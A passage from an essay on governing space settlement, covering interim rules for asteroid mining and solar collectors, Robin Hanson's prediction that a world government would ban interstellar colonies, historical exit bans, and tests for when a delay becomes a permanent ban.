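People could adopt something like Forethought's property rule, and heed 80,000 Hours' warning against hasty settlement, before they agree on a final division of the galaxy. An interim rule could let companies sell what they extract without giving them permanent title to an asteroid or an orbit. It could also stop earlier use from counting towards a larger share later. Stone would build caution and wide participation into the rules on asteroid mining, space-based solar power and manufacturing in space, because rules for solar swarms will probably develop from them.

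A cap on each party's collectors would guard against a takeover of the Sun's energy but would not prevent launches. Even a cap of one millionth of the Sun's output would allow a party about 20 million times humanity's present energy use. At that rate, it could collect the energy for a 500-tonne probe in less than two seconds. The regime therefore needs separate limits on collectors and departures. The interim rules should also expire on a fixed date, since companies that had invested heavily under them would otherwise try to make them permanent.

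### When a delay becomes a ban

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts that governments will ban interstellar colonies for good. He reasons that because human organisations have kept growing, a strong world government is likely within centuries. It would manage economic competition, population growth and changes in values, and its citizens would come to rely on this. Independent colonies could undo that management by letting their populations explode, changing their values and outcompeting industries at home. They would also lower the status of the people in charge. Since a single colony that escaped control could cancel every success elsewhere, a ban would look safer than supervision.

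Hanson made this argument while writing about aliens, but it doesn't depend on them. It assumes a world government that stays strong for centuries, which is conjecture. Hanson describes the temptation to prevent departures but doesn't favour giving in to it. His Overcoming Bias post *Our Likely Future Filter* lists four possible long-run outcomes. In one, free expeditions settle other stars and restart a healthy competition between cultures, though he concedes that Earth might soon have to fight the settlers for control.

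A determined state can stop almost everyone from leaving, though not quite all. One reader of Overcoming Bias doubts that any ban could be complete, because thousands of people a year escape even from North Korea, but that figure is out of date. Nearly 3,000 North Koreans reached South Korea in 2009, and only 67 did in 2022, after the government had sealed the border during the pandemic. A starship is also much harder to hide than a person crossing a river. Another reader mentions Ming China, which gave up its great ocean voyages in the fifteenth century. The Ming government also banned private overseas trade from 1371 to 1567, with varying strictness, and smugglers evaded the ban throughout.

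Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, collects proposals for delays that range from centuries to a million years. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* adds that a ban on interstellar settlement would eventually limit resources, and that people who deliberate without competition or necessity may lose touch with reality. Resource limits are centuries away at ordinary rates of growth, but the loss of touch with reality could begin much sooner and would be hard to notice from inside a stagnant society.

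The clearest sign that a delay has become permanent is that the reason for it has changed from one that work can remove to one that it cannot. For example, work could resolve the objection that the enforcer has not passed its trial, but the objection that colonies might come to disagree with us will be as true in ten thousand years as it is today, because the stars will still be light-years away. A treaty could allow extensions only for reasons that work can remove, and require each extension to name the work that remains. It could leave the decision on whether that work is finished to people who would not lose their positions if ships began to leave.
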